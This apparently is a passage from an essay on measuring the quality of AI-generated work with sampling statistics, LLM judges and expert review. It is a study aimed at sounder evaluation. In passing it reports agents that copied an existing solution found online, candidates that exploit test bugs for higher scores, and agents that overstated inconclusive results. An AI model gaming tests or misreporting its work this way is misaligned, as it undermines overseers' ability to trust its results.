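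If experts check 60 random candidates and find all of them sound, they can be 95% confident that less than about 5% of the whole group is bad. If one of the 60 is bad, that limit rises to nearly 8%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 checks with no bad candidates. For the 445 unflagged tasks, 60 checks that found no broken tasks would have given 95% confidence that no more than about 22 were broken.

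If a spot check takes half an hour and a reviewer earns $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid researchers, 60 checks cost $4,500 and 3,000 cost $225,000.

The rule assumes that reviewers never miss a fault. If they notice a bad candidate only with probability *d*, the limit becomes 3/(*md*), so reviewers who miss half the faults need twice as many checks to reach the same limit. False alarms also matter. Reviewers who reject 32% of sound patches, as METR's maintainers would have done if every human patch was sound, have almost no chance of passing 60 sound patches in a row. With such reviewers, the estimate has to include their error rates, as in the formula for *g*.

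The limit also applies only to the group as a whole, not to its highest-scoring candidate. Suppose 10,000 candidates pass the tests and 100 of them exploit a bug that gives them higher scores than any honest candidate. A random sample of 60 has a 55% chance of containing none of the 100. The experts would correctly conclude that less than 5% of the candidates are bad, even though the highest-scoring candidate is one of the bad ones. Someone who plans to use only that candidate should have experts examine it.

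The limit also stops being reliable if the search continues. An exploit that was rare or absent when the experts took their sample can soon become common, perhaps within a few dozen candidates in a search like Vesper's, so the experts need a new sample at each stage. If they calculate ten separate 95% limits, however, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach about 40%. To keep that chance to 5% over ten stages, they need about 104 clean checks per stage, instead of 60, to establish the 5% limit.

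### Correcting cheap scores with a few human verdicts

When many candidates are bad, experts usually want an estimate of how many, and an automatic judge can make that estimate more precise. The method is called *prediction-powered inference*. The judge scores all *N* candidates, experts check a random *m* of them, and the average difference between the two corrects the judge's average:

(1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/m) Σ (Yⱼ − fⱼ).

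Here *f* is the judge's score and *Y* is the expert's verdict. The first sum covers all the candidates, and the second covers only those the experts checked.

Suppose an LLM judge approves 60% of 10,000 patches, and experts check 200 of the 10,000 at random. In this sample, the judge approves 18 patches that the experts reject and rejects two that they approve. The correction is (2 − 18)/200, or −8 percentage points, so an estimated 52% of the patches are good.

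The variance of the estimate is approximately

var(f)/N + var(Y − f)/m.

In this example, the 95% margin of error is about 4.3 points. The experts' 200 verdicts alone would have given a margin of 6.9 points, and reaching 4.3 without the judge would have taken about 500 expert verdicts.

The gain depends on how often the judge and the experts agree. If they had disagreed on 50 of the 200 patches instead of 20, with the same correction of −8 points, the margin would have been 6.9 points, no narrower than without the judge. A judge that disagreed with the experts even more often would widen the margin, although giving its scores less weight can largely prevent this.

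The method can correct an error that a whole panel of judges shares, which averaging their scores cannot do. If every judge overrates the same kind of patch, the experts' verdicts lower the estimate by the right amount on average. But the method estimates only an average, so it does not show which unchecked patches the judges overrated and cannot be used to choose a winner. The correction also becomes out of date when a search starts optimizing against the judges, because they will tend to overrate the new candidates more. Finally, the method assumes that the experts' verdicts are correct.

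### How often experts agree

METR's maintainers accepted about two-thirds of the patches that their own projects had once accepted, so even expert verdicts on working code vary. Research proposals are harder to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and models judge proposals for AI safety experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

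Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after a discussion. Baig and colleagues built a benchmark from the 92 pairs that had a confident preference and scores at least two points apart. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time.

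Agreement is not the same as accuracy. If two reviewers are each right with probability *a* and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

An agreement rate of 53% would then mean that each reviewer is right about 62% of the time, and 77% would mean about 87%. If reviewers share some mistaken beliefs, they are less accurate than this. The 77% also comes from cases selected for being clear. Agreement on ordinary proposals would be closer to 53%, so one reviewer's verdict in a spot check would be only slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

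Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A second reader can correct such mistakes. But more careful reading would not settle the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations about how AI systems would behave or how well a technique would work, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

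Models did worse than the researchers on the benchmark. Claude Fable 5 got 60% right, and every other model scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. With only 92 pairs, a score can easily be ten points off by luck, so the ranking of the models means little. But there is no sign that general progress has made models good at this task, and a model with these scores would add almost nothing to a few human verdicts.

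### Experts grading whole projects

Experts may be more reliable when they know a question thoroughly and have a finished project to examine. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) created these conditions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call *shadow evaluations*. The Princeton-led team found researchers who had written two unpublished papers under review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It gave each paper's research question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The agent could not look up the findings because they were not yet public. The researchers who had written the original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

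They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented inconclusive negative results as important findings. A second attempt at one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way.

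AI reviewers had already flagged many of these problems. The agents sent them drafts dozens of times, never received an acceptance, and responded mainly by adding caveats. The AI reviewers reached the same verdict as the experts, but their criticism did not lead to better research.

Anonymous conference reviewers would be a weaker check. Kirgis and colleagues recount that NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Repeated attempts can also get bad work past reviewers, as they can with other imperfect evaluators. A developer can submit many machine-written papers and mention only those accepted. If each bad paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

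Epoch AI can use its staff's own work as a standard. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), it tested models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade a person's work. The October round covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models scored 65% on average.

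Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task in the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of automatic benchmarks. Hand grading revealed a difference that the combined benchmark scores did not. But the tasks come from a single organization, and its standards may reward habits that other employers would not care about.

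### Knowing that a machine did the work

The authors in the shadow evaluations knew that an AI had written the papers, and had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. They may have marked down a different approach or expected less of a machine. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges both risks, and adds that the study's leaders are known for a particular position in the debate over AI progress. Still, a modest bias could not explain scores of 1 and 2 out of 6. It would matter much more for a paper close to the threshold.

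METR hid the source of each patch, but maintainers could still have guessed it. AI-written code often has a recognizable style, and a maintainer might remember a human patch that the project had accepted. The human patches still showed how strict the maintainers were with good work. A shadow evaluation could similarly have the authors also grade a paper by a human team given the same question and the same six days.

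Hiding the source of the work from reviewers can also make them miss cheating. In METR's 2025 study, the staff knew they were checking an AI's work and looked for cheating. They found that the agent had sometimes located the original developer's solution online, and excluded those runs. A reviewer who saw only a copied patch would probably have accepted it because the code was good. One person could judge the quality of the work without knowing its source, while another examines the records of how it was made.

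### Work that reviewers cannot judge

As candidates become more sophisticated, reviewers will miss more of their faults, and a clean sample will be weaker evidence of quality. If reviewers notice only one fault in ten, half of the candidates could be bad even after 60 clean checks. Reviewers may not realize that their detection rate has fallen, because a fault they miss looks the same to them as good work.

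Teams can measure *d*, the share of faults that reviewers catch, by planting known faults among the candidates, much as Yu and colleagues planned to do for their LLM judge. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted faults, *d* is about 0.8. If they also find no faults in 60 unaltered candidates, the share of bad candidates is probably no more than about 6%. This can work even when candidates are hard to check, because introducing a subtle error is often easier than finding one. But the measured rate covers only the kinds of fault that people thought to plant, and the search may have produced candidates with other kinds.

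AI assistance can also raise the detection rate, but reviewers may adopt the assistant's mistakes. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI had its engineers judge each task themselves before they could use the automatic analysis as supporting context. This precaution is especially important when the assistant resembles the model that produced the work, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

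For some questions, nobody can say what a correct verdict would be, so an expert's approval is only another proxy. Many of the proposals in *TASTE* concern the risks of future AI systems, and the researchers' different expectations about those systems may not be resolved for years. In a programming project, developers can at least run a disputed patch and see whether it fails.
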